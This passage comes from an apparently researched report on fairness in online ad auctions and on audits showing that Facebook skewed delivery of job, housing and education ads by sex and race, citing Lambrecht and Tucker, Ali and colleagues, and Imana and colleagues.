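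Total-variation fairness, the stronger guarantee, is harder to provide. Chawla and Jagadeesan found that the auctions they designed to meet value stability do not always meet it. They offer a compromise, subset fairness, which protects a chosen list of sets. It would work for well-paid jobs if the list included them as a set.

Small gaps can also add up over time. If Alice has a 2% chance of seeing a job ad on each visit and Bob has a 4% chance, and each visit is a new draw, then after ten visits 18% of people like Alice and 34% of people like Bob will have seen it at least once. The gap peaks at about 25 points after 34 visits and then shrinks. Dwork and Ilvento prove a similar result for students who apply to several colleges, each of which admits students fairly. They expect advertising to mostly avoid this problem because ads repeat so often, as long as nobody is systematically excluded.

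### Who decides which people are similar?

All of these definitions take the distances between people as given. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that justifying them was one of the hardest parts of their framework. They suggested that a regulator might impose the distances, or a civil rights organisation might propose them. They also said the distances should be public and open to revision.

Critics think this puts off the main question. According to *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), agreeing on a measure of similarity seems to require solving a hard fairness problem first. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls similarity between people "an essentially contested construct", meaning that reasonable people disagree about what it consists of. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) goes further and calls the principle of treating like cases alike empty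 until someone decides what makes them alike. For a job ad, someone has to decide whether an engineer who took five years off to raise children is similar to one who did not. If the measure places them far apart, showing them different jobs counts as fair.

One reply is to collect human judgements. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) accepts that the lack of a measure has kept individual fairness out of practical use. The paper gives methods for approximating one by asking a knowledgeable and unbiased arbiter a limited number of questions. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes asking a panel of experts to score a small sample of pairs. A sample cannot guarantee fairness for every pair, so the paper aims for a weaker guarantee. Both methods reduce the amount of human judgement needed, but someone still has to choose the arbiter or panel.

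Chawla and Jagadeesan reply that the platform doesn't need to know the distances. If every advertiser bids similar amounts for people a small distance apart, the auction can work from the bids alone. This is useful when the information behind the distances is sensitive or when the platform can't legally use it. But an outside auditor has to check that the bids are fair, and still needs the distances to do so.

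The objection is a serious obstacle to certifying a real auction as individually fair. It does less to weaken the finding that competition can create unfairness, because Dwork and Ilvento's theorem holds for any non-trivial distances. People who disagree about who is similar to whom will disagree about which outcomes are unfair, but the problem arises under almost any view of similarity.

### Bias within the permitted differences

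The bid-ratio condition limits the size of a difference in bids but not its direction. If similar men and women are 0.02 apart and l = 1, an employer may bid 4% more on each man than on a similar woman. Every pair meets the condition, even though all the differences favour men. In the earlier example of an employer and a retailer, a difference of about this size was enough for a job ad to be shown mostly to men.

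A defender of the condition can answer that equally qualified men and women should be at distance 0, where only identical bids are fair. That would rule out the pattern in principle, but bids depend on noisy predictions and will rarely match to the cent, so an auditor would have to allow some tolerance. Comparing average bids for men and women would reveal a consistent difference, though it tests groups rather than individuals.

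Chawla and Jagadeesan make advertisers responsible for their bids, which an auditor checks, and make the platform responsible only for unfairness that the auction adds. This works well when advertisers choose their own bids. On Meta's platforms, however, Meta largely determines the bids, so an auditor checking them would largely be auditing Meta.

It is also unclear which differences count as bias. Dwork and Ilvento consider it debatable whether sellers of household goods can fairly bid more for women than for men, though they see a clear justification for sellers of maternity clothes. They also show that unfair-looking bids can produce a fair result. In the example where the retailer bids on Alice 60% of the time and wins every tie, the employer could bid on Alice every time and on Bob half the time. The job ad would then reach each of them 40% of the time. An auditor who checked only the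 employer's bids would object, even though Alice and Bob are equally qualified and had the same chance of seeing the ad.

### People who want different ads

Multiple-task fairness can also be too strict. Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan illustrate this with a "jack of all trades" who is qualified for ads in every category. Suppose there are ten categories with one advertiser each, ten specialists, one for each category, and Jack, who is as qualified as each specialist in that specialist's category. Each person has one ad slot, so Jack's chances of seeing the ten ads add up to at most 100%. Each specialist must see their own ad exactly as often as Jack sees it, which is at most 10% of the time on average. All eleven slots could have shown suitable ads, but under multiple-task fairness no more than two do on average, and Jack gains nothing from the restriction.

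Envy-freeness, an older idea from economics, is based on people's preferences instead of their qualifications. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's. Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan adapt this to advertising by letting each person choose the categories they care about. The platform must then show that person ads from those categories, in total, at least as often as it shows them to anyone else. If Alice wants job ads and Bob wants credit card ads, each can see what they asked for every time. Choosing between the two ads by coin toss for each person would be multiple-task fair, but both would be worse off because they would see the ads they want only half the time.

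They combine this rule with total-variation fairness inside each category and call the result compositional fairness. Someone who asks for both jobs and household goods may see fewer job ads than someone who asks only for jobs, but if the two are similarly qualified, they must see a similar mix of well-paid and badly paid jobs. This protects a parent who states a preference for job ads from losing them to a toy shop, but it doesn't protect a parent who never sets a preference.

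Envy-freeness ignores qualifications, which causes trouble when many people want the same thing. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) describes a careers fair where three equally qualified students each prefer a different employer. Giving each student their first choice satisfies envy-freeness but violates individual fairness, which requires all three to have similar chances of each interview. But if a fourth student with much lower grades also wants one of those interviews and doesn't get it, the outcome violates envy-freeness, which seems unreasonable.

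Their solution is preference-informed individual fairness. Alice's allocation meets this standard relative to Bob's if she likes it at least as much as some alternative that would have been individually fair to her, given what Bob received. *On Fairness and Stability in Two-Sided Matchings* (2021), which applies the idea to doctors, gives a simpler version in which two people at distance 0 either get the same allocation or each prefer their own. This allows a parent to see fewer job ads than an equally qualified non-parent if the parent prefers toy ads, but not if the parent prefers job ads.

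Multiple-task fairness can greatly reduce the benefit people get from ads. Suppose everyone gets 1 unit of benefit from a general ad, and a tenth of people would get 10 units from a specialised ad that is worthless to the rest. Showing everyone the ad that benefits them most gives an average benefit of 1.9. Under multiple-task fairness, everyone must have the same chance of seeing the general ad, and the average can't exceed 1. Kim and colleagues prove that with more ads of this kind, the ratio of the first average to the second can come arbitrarily close to the number of ads. This holds even when the distance between two people for each ad is the difference in how much they benefit from it.

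A rule based on preferences can still permit bad outcomes. Suppose everyone wants to see a job ad, and two other ads are worthless to everyone. The platform earns 51 cents each time it shows the job ad. It earns $1 for showing the first worthless ad to a man or the second to a woman, and nothing if it swaps them. If it had to treat everyone alike in an audience with equal numbers of men and women, it would choose the job ad, because either worthless ad would earn an average of 50 cents. The preference-informed rule lets it show men the first worthless ad and women the second, so that nobody sees the job ad, because neither group would prefer the ad the other sees. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a minimum level of benefit where this is a concern.

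The platform also has to know what people want. Kim and colleagues describe known preferences as their most demanding assumption and warn that a platform may estimate a minority's preferences less accurately. Platforms usually infer interest from behaviour, and Chawla, Rezvan and Sauerberg offer one version of fairness for that case. If advertisers value Alice and Bob similarly but the two have different click rates, their auction favours each of them on the ads that person is relatively more likely to click. This protects people only if clicks reflect what they want. In Meta's example of women and physics careers, the rule would treat lower interest as a preference and show women fewer of those jobs.

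Kim and colleagues accept that the law may sometimes require equal treatment even when it goes against people's preferences, but they don't address those cases, which may well include job and housing ads.

### Individuals and groups

Regulators usually compare groups, because they can count men and women without measuring how similar any two people are. Group parity requires groups to receive an ad in stated proportions. Dwork and colleagues worked out when individual fairness also produces group parity. If each member of one group is paired with a member of another group of equal size, the smallest possible average distance within pairs is called the earthmover distance. It is the largest gap that individual fairness allows between the groups' chances of seeing an ad. If men and women have the same range of qualifications, the distance is 0 and both groups have the same chance. If it is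 0.1, their chances may differ by up to 10 percentage points.

A group target can also force a platform to treat similar people differently. Dwork and Ilvento's proof amounts to the following case. An audience contains 100 women and 500 men with the same range of qualifications, and the ad will reach 200 people, half of whom must be women. Every woman sees the ad but only one man in five does, so a woman's chance of seeing it is 80 percentage points higher than an equally qualified man's. The conflict comes from the choice of target. If the target were one-sixth women, matching the audience, everyone could have a one-in-three chance of seeing the ad.

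Changing how similarity is measured can also remove the conflict. Dwork and colleagues mention college admissions offices that add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. Two students with different raw scores can then count as similar, and treating them alike may also narrow the gap between groups. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) also tries to reconcile the two approaches. It rejects the idea that only individual fairness judges people on their own merits, and argues that neither kind of measure truly treats people as individuals.

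An ad can reach men and women at equal rates and still be delivered unfairly. An employer could, for example, show its ad to the best-qualified men and the least-qualified women in equal numbers. Dwork and Ilvento show that something similar can happen unintentionally when an employer tries to correct for competition. Suppose half the women in an audience are mothers, and sellers of household goods always outbid the employer for them. The employer reaches half the men and half the other women, which is a quarter of women overall. To restore parity, it raises its bids on women until it reaches every woman who isn't a mother. Its ad now reaches 50% of men and 50% of women, but no mothers. If its data don't record who has children, the employer can't detect this.

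## Does competition for attention keep job ads from women?

If retailers pay more to reach women than men, an employer that bids the same amount for everyone will lose more of its auctions for women. Economists call this crowding out. Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, looked for it in a real campaign and concluded that crowding out was the most likely reason Facebook showed an ad for science careers to more men than women.

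### One ad in 191 countries

Lambrecht and Tucker worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM). Its ad consisted of a picture and the words "Information about STEM careers". The website ran a separate Facebook campaign in each of 191 countries and targeted all adult men and women. It offered at most 20 cents per click and paused each campaign at the end of the day once more than 5,000 people had seen the ad. In 29 countries, mostly wealthy ones such as the US and the UK, the ad failed to reach 5,000 people within a week, so the website raised its bid there, to at most 60 cents.

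Facebook reported the results by country, age group and sex. The totals for all countries were:

| Age | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Women's impressions per 100 for men | Click rate, men | Click rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 87 | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 75 | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 69 | 0.12% | 0.17% |
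| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 73 | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 84 | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 80 | 0.16% | 0.21% |
| All | 2,531,798 | 1,983,915 | 78 | 0.14% | 0.18% |

Men received 28% more impressions than women. The difference in reach was larger, because the women who saw the ad saw it more often than the men did. On average, the ad reached 228 fewer women than men in each country and age group. With men and women counted separately, the average group had 616 viewers, so the ad reached over 40% more men than women. Fewer women would see the ad, but more often, if rival advertisers kept outbidding the website for certain women and ignored others. Facebook supplied only group totals, so Lambrecht and Tucker couldn't check which women missed the ad.

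### Were women less interested?

Women clicked on the ad at a higher rate than men in every age group. Lambrecht and Tucker treat this as ruling out the possibility that Facebook, which favours people who are likely to click, showed the ad to more men because men clicked more. They also asked 152 Americans how likely they would be to click on the ad, on a scale from 1 to 5. Men averaged 2.05 and women 2.11, which is not a significant difference.

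The click rates are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover only people who saw the ad. If women were expensive to reach, the ad would have won auctions mainly for the women Facebook considered most likely to click. Those women could click more often than the men who saw the ad even if women in general were no more interested than men. The survey avoids this problem, but it covers only one country and measures imagined clicks rather than real ones.

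Women may also have seen the ad less often because fewer of them used Facebook. Lambrecht and Tucker respond that women made up 54% of Facebook's US users and were more active than men. Their worldwide figures are less clear, with women accounting for 59% of active users but only 44% of profiles. Women also received 44% of the ad's impressions, but the match with their share of profiles may be a coincidence, since the campaign gave small countries almost as much weight as large ones. A better test would compare the ad's viewers in each country with that country's Facebook users, but Lambrecht and Tucker don't report one.

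### Did Facebook's system pick up local attitudes?

An ad system trained on past behaviour might learn that advertisers in some countries rarely show job ads to women. To test this, Lambrecht and Tucker compared countries using World Bank figures on women's employment, primary schooling, secondary schooling, and legal and social equality. On each of the four measures, the shortfall in women reached did not differ significantly between countries above the median and the rest.

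Lambrecht and Tucker's results for impressions are more mixed. In countries with high secondary schooling for girls, women received about 200 fewer impressions than men per age group, compared with about 600 fewer elsewhere, which fits the idea that local attitudes mattered. But in countries where many women work, the shortfall was about 780 impressions, compared with 330 elsewhere, the opposite of what that idea implies. The World Bank had no data for many countries (the equality index covered only 42), and Lambrecht and Tucker grouped these with the low scorers, which makes the comparison less reliable. Local attitudes therefore look like a poor explanation, though this test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

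### The price of reaching women

Facebook used to suggest how much an advertiser should bid to have a good chance of reaching a given audience. Lambrecht and Tucker collected these suggestions for each sex and age group. The average was 45 cents, and Facebook suggested about 5 cents more for women than for men. The premium was about 13 cents for women aged 25–34 and 10 cents for those aged 35–44, two of the groups that missed the most impressions. But women aged 45–54 received 27% fewer impressions than men of that age, even though their premium was only about 3 cents.

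Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that other advertisers bid more for women because women make more household purchases. They cite an estimate that women control $4.3 trillion of the $5.9 trillion that US consumers spend. They also found that, in campaigns by an online retailer of household and fashion goods, women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men who clicked to put something in their shopping cart.

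The STEM website paid an average of 12 cents per click for both sexes, which seems to contradict this explanation. Tucker told Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* that the remaining difference can add up, but it was about a thousandth of a cent. A better answer, which Lambrecht and Tucker also give, is that the website never paid for the auctions it lost, so the average excludes them.

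The average price an employer pays can understate how much competition keeps its ad from women. Suppose an employer bids $4 per thousand impressions for everyone, and the winner of each auction pays the runner-up's bid. The highest rival bid for a man is equally likely to fall anywhere between $1 and $6. Rival bids for women are 20% higher, so they range from $1.20 to $7.20. The employer wins 60% of the auctions for men and 47% of those for women, so men get 29% more impressions. Yet it pays an average of $2.50 per thousand for men and $2.60 for women, only 4% more, because the average excludes the auctions it lost to bids above $4. To win 60% of the auctions for women, it would have to bid $4.80 for them and pay an average of $3.

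A smaller bid makes the imbalance worse. At $2, the employer wins 20% of the auctions for men and 13% of those for women, so men get 50% more impressions. *Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns* (2023) found the same pattern in a simulation where clicks from women cost 10% more. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) found that real Facebook ads with larger daily budgets reached a larger share of women.

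### The same ad on Google, Instagram and Twitter

Lambrecht and Tucker ran similar ads on three other platforms in the United States, and men received more impressions than women on all three. The costs below are calculated from their figures for clicks and spending.

| Platform | Impressions, women | Impressions, men | Cost per 1,000, women | Cost per 1,000, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (191 countries) | 1,983,915 | 2,531,798 | $0.21 | $0.17 |
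| Google display ads | 26,817 | 38,000 | $3.42 | $1.84 |
| Instagram | 1,560 | 9,595 | $4.70 | $5.61 |
| Twitter | 52,363 | 66,243 | $0.59 | $0.71 |

The Google result supports the price explanation, since impressions shown to women cost nearly twice as much as those shown to men. On Instagram and Twitter, women's impressions were cheaper than men's. Instagram was the only platform where men clicked more often than women, at more than twice the rate, so predicted interest probably accounts for much of the very large gap there. Twitter didn't report click rates by sex.

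These costs also leave out the auctions the ad lost, so crowding out could still have happened on Instagram or Twitter. But they make it hard to claim that one mechanism explains all four platforms. Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence about rival bids suggestive rather than conclusive, because they couldn't observe how the ad algorithm worked. They also tested only one ad. They expect other designs and messages to give similar results, but had no data to check this.

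### Why the advertiser couldn't easily fix it

The website would have had trouble noticing the price difference because Facebook showed advertisers one average suggested bid for their whole audience. Lambrecht and Tucker had to request the figures for each group separately.

The obvious remedy is to run separate campaigns for men and women, with a higher bid for women. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, Facebook rejected the ad because its rules did not let advertisers exclude either sex from a job ad. The rules were meant to keep employers within US discrimination law, but Lambrecht and Tucker considered it unsettled whether that law would forbid targeting meant to even out an ad's audience. The 2019 settlement later removed sex from Facebook's targeting options for job ads. According to *Into the Unknown*, US advertisers on other platforms face similar restrictions. The ban has a drawback,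 because Imana and colleagues found that dividing a budget between groups reached more people than Meta's own correction did.

Advertisers can still raise their bid for everyone, but this is expensive and may not help much. If the employer in the example raised its bid by half, to $6, it would win every auction for men and 80% of those for women, so men would still get 25% more impressions than women.

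Addressing the ad to women may not narrow the gap either. In *STEM and teens*, Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2018) advertised a French computer science school to pupils aged 16 to 19 at 101 high schools. At about half the schools, chosen at random, the ad described the average graduate salary of €41,400 as the salary "for women". Both girls and boys at those schools received fewer impressions, about 16% fewer overall, and the gap between them did not change significantly.

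### Do women still cost more to reach?

Mehrjoo, Cuevas and Cuevas (2024), in *Online advertisement in a pink-colored market*, collected Facebook's ad price estimates for 227 countries and territories between November 2022 and January 2023. They compared the prices of reaching men and women with the same interest in the same country, for 10,000 interests. Ads to women cost more per impression in 79% of these comparisons, and the median premium was 19%. The paper gives other medians elsewhere, including 14% and 30%. The premium appeared in every industry they examined, including careers, where it was around 14%.

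The cost per click, however, was almost the same for both sexes, with a median premium of 1.2%. The estimates imply that women click more often, so advertisers who pay by the click can offer more to show an ad to a woman. Such an advertiser will lose women disproportionately only if their higher click rates help it less than they help its rivals, or if its rivals value women's clicks more. In Lambrecht and Tucker's study, women's click rate was 25% higher than men's, which would have been enough to offset a 19% premium if Facebook had correctly predicted that difference for women in general.

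The premium was also higher in richer countries, with a median of 31% in the most developed countries and 5% in the least developed. If price were the main cause of the gap in Lambrecht and Tucker's study, the gap should have been much smaller in poor countries, but they found no significant difference between richer and poorer ones. Prices may have changed in the six years between the two studies. If they didn't, something else must have kept the ad from women in poor countries, plausibly a shortage of women on Facebook.

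Prices from real campaigns in the United States give less support for a premium. In *Pricing Power in Advertising Markets*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and colleagues (2024) bought Facebook ads for a charity in 2017, with a separate $20 daily budget for each sex and age group. They also analysed another research team's ads from 2018. Neither sex consistently cost more. Age made a much bigger difference, with the oldest users costing 3.4 times as much per impression as the youngest in the 2017 campaign and 1.8 times as much in the 2018 one.

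Gentzkow and colleagues explain this by how easily advertisers can reach people elsewhere. A platform can charge more for people who rarely use its competitors. Older people use less social media, so they cost more to reach there. Older people and women watch more television, so they cost less to reach on it. SIEPR's *Why advertisers pay more to reach viewers who watch less*, a Stanford research summary, puts the price of reaching men aged 18 to 34 on television at up to three times that of women and older adults. By this reasoning, crowding out on social media may be a bigger problem for older jobseekers than for women.

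### Gaps that price doesn't explain

The French campaign challenges the competition explanation more directly. Girls received 12% fewer impressions than boys, although the price per thousand impressions was almost identical, at €0.395 for girls and €0.389 for boys. Cecere and colleagues attribute the gap to stereotyping by the algorithm. Their evidence doesn't establish that, since the ad could have lost more auctions for girls even at equal prices, but there was no premium for teenage girls in Lambrecht and Tucker's data either. The harm was also smaller than the impression count suggests, because the ad reached nearly equal numbers of girls and boys, and boys saw it more often.

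Early results can also affect which ad a platform favours. In a later test described in Institut Mines-Télécom's *Social media*, the French team and Tucker advertised an engineering school on Snapchat with four different photos. A photo of a man attracted the most visits from Parisians on the first day, and Snapchat then favoured that photo in other cities too.

The most recent price data come from the Google Search campaign for small business owners in *Into the Unknown*. For six weeks in early 2025, a US state agency seeking clicks spent equal amounts on ads aimed at men and ads aimed at women. Men still received 52% of the impressions, which implies that each impression shown to a woman cost about 10% more.

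Before that, the agency had run two campaigns for 31 weeks without targeting either sex. They had the same ads, keywords and average daily budget, but the agency set one to get as many clicks as possible and the other to get as many further clicks as possible on its website. Among people whose sex Google had inferred, men received 55% of the impressions in the first campaign and 49% in the second. Both campaigns faced much the same competition for women's attention, so the price of reaching women can't explain the difference.

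## Does delivery skew when targeting is neutral and competition is the same?

An employer whose ad reaches mostly men can't tell why from the platform's figures. Rivals may have outbid it for women, more men may have been online, or the platform may have predicted that men would be more interested in the job. Auditors, outside researchers who test platforms by buying ads, can largely rule out the first two explanations by running ads in pairs. On Facebook, the two ads in a pair have repeatedly reached very different audiences.

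### How paired ads work

An auditor runs two ads that differ only in content, at the same time and with the same audience, budget and bidding settings. One ad might offer work as a lumberjack and the other as a taxi driver. Anyone in the audience who opens Facebook is eligible for both ads, and other advertisers bid the same amount for that person whichever of the two is competing. If more men are online, or if retailers are bidding extra for women, both ads will tend to reach more men. A platform that ignored content would therefore deliver the two ads to audiences with the same make-up.

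The comparison audience for each ad is therefore the other ad's audience, and an even split has no special status. Two ads that each reach 60% men show no skew by this test, but two that reach 45% and 55% men do. Auditors check that the gap is too large to be chance with the statistic

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ and s₂ are men's shares of the people each ad reached, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers reached, and s is men's share for both ads together. If the platform treated the ads alike, Z would fall outside ±1.96 only about one time in 20. When each ad reaches 2,000 people, a gap of about 3 percentage points is enough.

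### Working out the race of an ad's viewers

Facebook tells advertisers the age, sex and location of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues used location as a proxy for race. North Carolina publishes a voter register that lists each person's name, address and race. Ali and colleagues divided the state's largest media markets, the areas Facebook uses to report location, into two sets. They then uploaded lists that included voters of only one race from each area.

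| Area | Audience A | Audience B |
|---|---|---|
| Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
| Charlotte, Greensboro and two other areas | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |

When an ad is aimed at audience A, the auditor infers that viewers in Raleigh are white and viewers in Charlotte are Black. Running the same ad to audience B, where the races are swapped, shows whether an apparent racial difference is really a difference between cities.

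The auditors could not infer the race of about 10% of the ads' viewers because they were outside all these areas, probably because they had travelled or moved. The method also covers only voters who gave their race as Black or white, though they make up 93% of the register.

Equal lists don't produce equal audiences either, because the platform can only show ads to people whose details match an account. In their 2025 study, Imana and colleagues found that Meta matched lists with equal numbers of each group to an audience that was 43% Black and 57% white, and 45% male and 55% female. An auditor who compared one ad with a 50% benchmark would mistake this imbalance for delivery skew. Comparing two ads avoids the mistake, since both start from the same matched audience.

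### Budget, text and images

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads. They first varied only the budget, running copies of one ad at $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50 a day. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. The correlation between budget and men's share was −0.88 when they targeted all US adults and −0.73 when they targeted lists of random phone numbers. The result fits Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation that an ad with a low bid loses the more expensive auctions for women.

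The next tests kept the budget fixed, usually at $20 a day, and varied the content. The audience for a bodybuilding ad was more than 75% men on average, and the audience for a cosmetics ad was more than 90% women. To find out which part of the ad caused this, Ali and colleagues reduced both ads to a link and a blank image, then restored the parts one at a time. With only the links, the audience was 48% men for the ad that led to bodybuilding.com and 40% for the one that led to elle.com. Restoring the headline and text changed little, but restoring the image brought back the full gap.

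The researchers also swapped the images in the cosmetics and bodybuilding ads. Cosmetics text with a bodybuilding photo reached men and women about equally, while bodybuilding text with a cosmetics photo went mostly to women. In another run, they swapped the images six and a half hours after the ads went live, and within an hour the proportions of men and women had reversed. Men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly, so Facebook probably reacted to the new images rather than to viewers' behavior.

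### Images that only software can see

A further test more firmly ruled out viewers' reactions as the cause of the skew. Ali and colleagues chose five photos that would stereotypically interest men and five that would stereotypically interest women, then made copies that were 98% transparent. The copies looked like white squares on Facebook, but the files still contained the pictures.

When the audience was all US adults, men made up about 58% of the people reached by the ads with "masculine" photos and about 44% of those reached by the ads with "feminine" photos. The gap was smaller for the lists of phone numbers, at 43% against 39%, perhaps because a smaller audience gave Facebook less choice. In both cases, the invisible copies reached almost the same mix of people as the visible originals.

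Viewers can't react differently to two white squares, so Facebook's software must have analysed the image files and used the result to decide who should see each ad. The auditors could run this test only with Facebook's reach goal, which aims for as many viewers as possible, because Facebook increased the contrast under the traffic goal and made the hidden pictures visible. Predicted interest therefore seems to have affected delivery even when the advertiser had not asked for clicks.

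### Job and housing ads

Ali and colleagues then tested whether the same thing happened with ads for real opportunities. They began with music, where people's tastes might justify a difference. A link to the year's best albums reached an audience that was 45% white. The audience was 80% white for a list of country albums and 13% white for a list of hip-hop albums.

The job ads covered 11 occupations and linked to real listings. Each occupation had five versions of the ad, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people. All the ads ran for 24 hours and targeted the same audience of about 900,000 white and 890,000 Black voters.

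The audience for the lumber industry ads was 90% men and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% women, and the audience for taxi company ads was 75% Black. Janitor ads reached an audience that was more than 65% women and more than 75% Black. The 11 occupations form 55 possible pairs, so a few gaps might look significant by chance, but most remained significant after the auditors corrected for this.

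The housing ads varied in whether the property was for rent or sale and whether it sounded cheap or luxurious. White people made up an estimated 27% of the audience for luxury rentals and 49% of the audience for cheap houses to buy. An unrelated ad that linked to Google, running at the same time, reached about as many Black people as the luxury rental ad did. Compared with that baseline, the ad for cheap houses was the unusual one because it went to white people more often. The housing ads showed little skew by sex.

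These results come from a few dozen ads that researchers wrote, so the figure for lumberjacks may not hold for every lumber company. The jobs also require different skills, so Meta could argue that its system showed lumber jobs mostly to men because more men have the relevant experience, and US law lets employers select people based on genuine qualifications.

### Jobs that need the same qualifications

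In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) paired job ads to test whether differences in qualifications explain the skew. Each pair advertised two real jobs that needed similar qualifications, but whose employers or industries had very different proportions of women. The two ads would reach similar audiences if delivery followed qualifications, but would reproduce the existing gender difference if Facebook had learned from past behaviour who tends to be associated with each company.

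| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (more than 50%) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% across car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (62% across jewellers) |

The ads used neutral wording, with a logo or a picture of an office. Imana and colleagues ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, with $50 per ad, and repeated the test with three audiences. They asked for conversions, so the platforms were meant to look for people likely to respond.

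On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant gap in the expected direction. For example, Instacart's ad reached a larger share of women than Domino's. Sapiezynski, who was not involved in the study, called the design "very clean" in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). He accepted that someone might argue that selling cars and selling jewellery need different qualifications, but thought the differences between delivering pizza and groceries were negligible.

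The design rules out qualifications as an explanation for Facebook's choices, but it doesn't rule out differences in interest. Someone who could do either job may still prefer one company. Women may respond to Instacart ads more often because they have used it or know someone who works there, so Facebook may have correctly predicted who would respond.

Imana and colleagues also tested how much of the gap came from the advertiser's goal. When they ran the Facebook pairs again with the reach goal, the gaps shrank, but seven of the nine remained significant. An employer may increase the skew by asking for applicants, but asking for viewers instead isn't enough to avoid it. The results of the two untargeted Google campaigns in *Into the Unknown*, which differed only in their goal, are consistent with this.

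#### A weaker test on LinkedIn

Eight of the nine LinkedIn comparisons showed no significant gap, and the ninth was barely significant (Z = 2.15). LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' sex, so Imana and colleagues inferred it from location, using lists of men from one half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half. LinkedIn hides counties with only one or two viewers, which left 31% to 44% of impressions unclassified in the trials with published counts.

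The remaining samples were small. In one LinkedIn trial of driver ads, women received 54% of the classified impressions for Instacart and 49% of those for Domino's. The auditors expected a gap in this direction on a skewed platform, but with 900 classified impressions, only a gap above about 6.5 points would have been statistically significant. The software engineering ads in the same set of trials differed by less than a point. A sample of this size would easily have detected gaps as large as Facebook's largest, so LinkedIn almost certainly had none like those, but it could have had a modest skew that this test missed.

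### For-profit and public colleges

Facebook's delivery also differed by race for ads that looked nearly identical. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) paired for-profit colleges with public universities. Black students make up 25% of students at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. For-profit colleges have a history of targeting racial minorities in their marketing, and their students tend to earn less and default on loans more often than comparable students elsewhere.

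The auditors chose colleges that offered part-time online degrees and, in most cases, admitted at least half of applicants, so that location and school grades would matter little. The most extreme case was Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, paired with Colorado State University, where 7% are. Each audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina, and every test also ran on a second audience with the areas reversed. The ads ran for 24 hours on a $50 budget, on various dates between April 2023 and April 2024.

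In the neutral version, the two ads had the same wording except for the college's name, and each had a picture of the college's campus or logo and a link to its site. The second version used ads the colleges had actually run. The figures are the for-profit ad's share of Black viewers minus the public college ad's, in percentage points, for each of the two audiences.

| For-profit college | Public university | Neutral ads | Colleges' own ads |
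|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer | Colorado State | 6 and 7 | 10 and 11 |
| American InterContinental | Fort Hays State | 3 and 2 | 12 and 13 |
| Monroe | Arizona State | 4 and 5 | 9 and 12 |

Every gap was in the expected direction, and all but the 2-point one were significant. The gaps were larger with the colleges' own ads, partly because of the photos the colleges chose. For-profit colleges more often pictured Black students and public colleges more often pictured white students, and the auditors picked ads that followed this pattern. The right-hand column therefore reflects how Facebook responded to the colleges' photos as well as to their names.

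Imana and colleagues repeated the experiment with three for-profit colleges that had faced legal action over deceptive marketing. Each college's ad reached an audience with a larger share of Black people than the ad for the public university it was paired with, and the difference was significant for two of the three. In one test, 52% of the people reached by DeVry University's ad were Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's.

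A skew of 3 or 7 points is small compared with the results for lumberjack ads, and the auditors acknowledge they couldn't fully control for how well people knew each college. But if a college serves its students badly, a group can be worse off for making up more of its ad's audience. Meta's Variance Reduction System doesn't cover education ads.

### Tests in Europe and elsewhere

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit campaign group, found gaps as wide as any in the American studies. For *Automated discrimination*, it advertised six kinds of job in five countries, targeting the ads only by location. In Germany, Facebook showed the truck driver ad to 4,864 men and 386 women (93% men). It showed the child care ad, which ran at the same time, to 258 men and 6,456 women (4% men).

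AlgorithmWatch used the masculine form of each job title, which could have discouraged women. In a follow-up in France, it tried gender-neutral and feminine titles for truck drivers, and replaced the picture of a truck with one of a country road or cosmetics. Facebook appeared to rely mostly on the picture, as in the American tests. On Google, the most male and most female audiences never differed by more than 20 points, and in Germany the truck driver ad reached the largest share of women. But the two platforms are hard to compare because AlgorithmWatch had to set its Google bids by hand, while Facebook chose bids automatically.

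The campaign group Global Witness ran job ads on Facebook in the UK in 2021. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw the ad for pilots. Women made up 95% of the people who saw the ad for nursery nurses and 77% of those who saw the ad for psychologists. Facebook replied that its system tries to show people the ads they will be most interested in.

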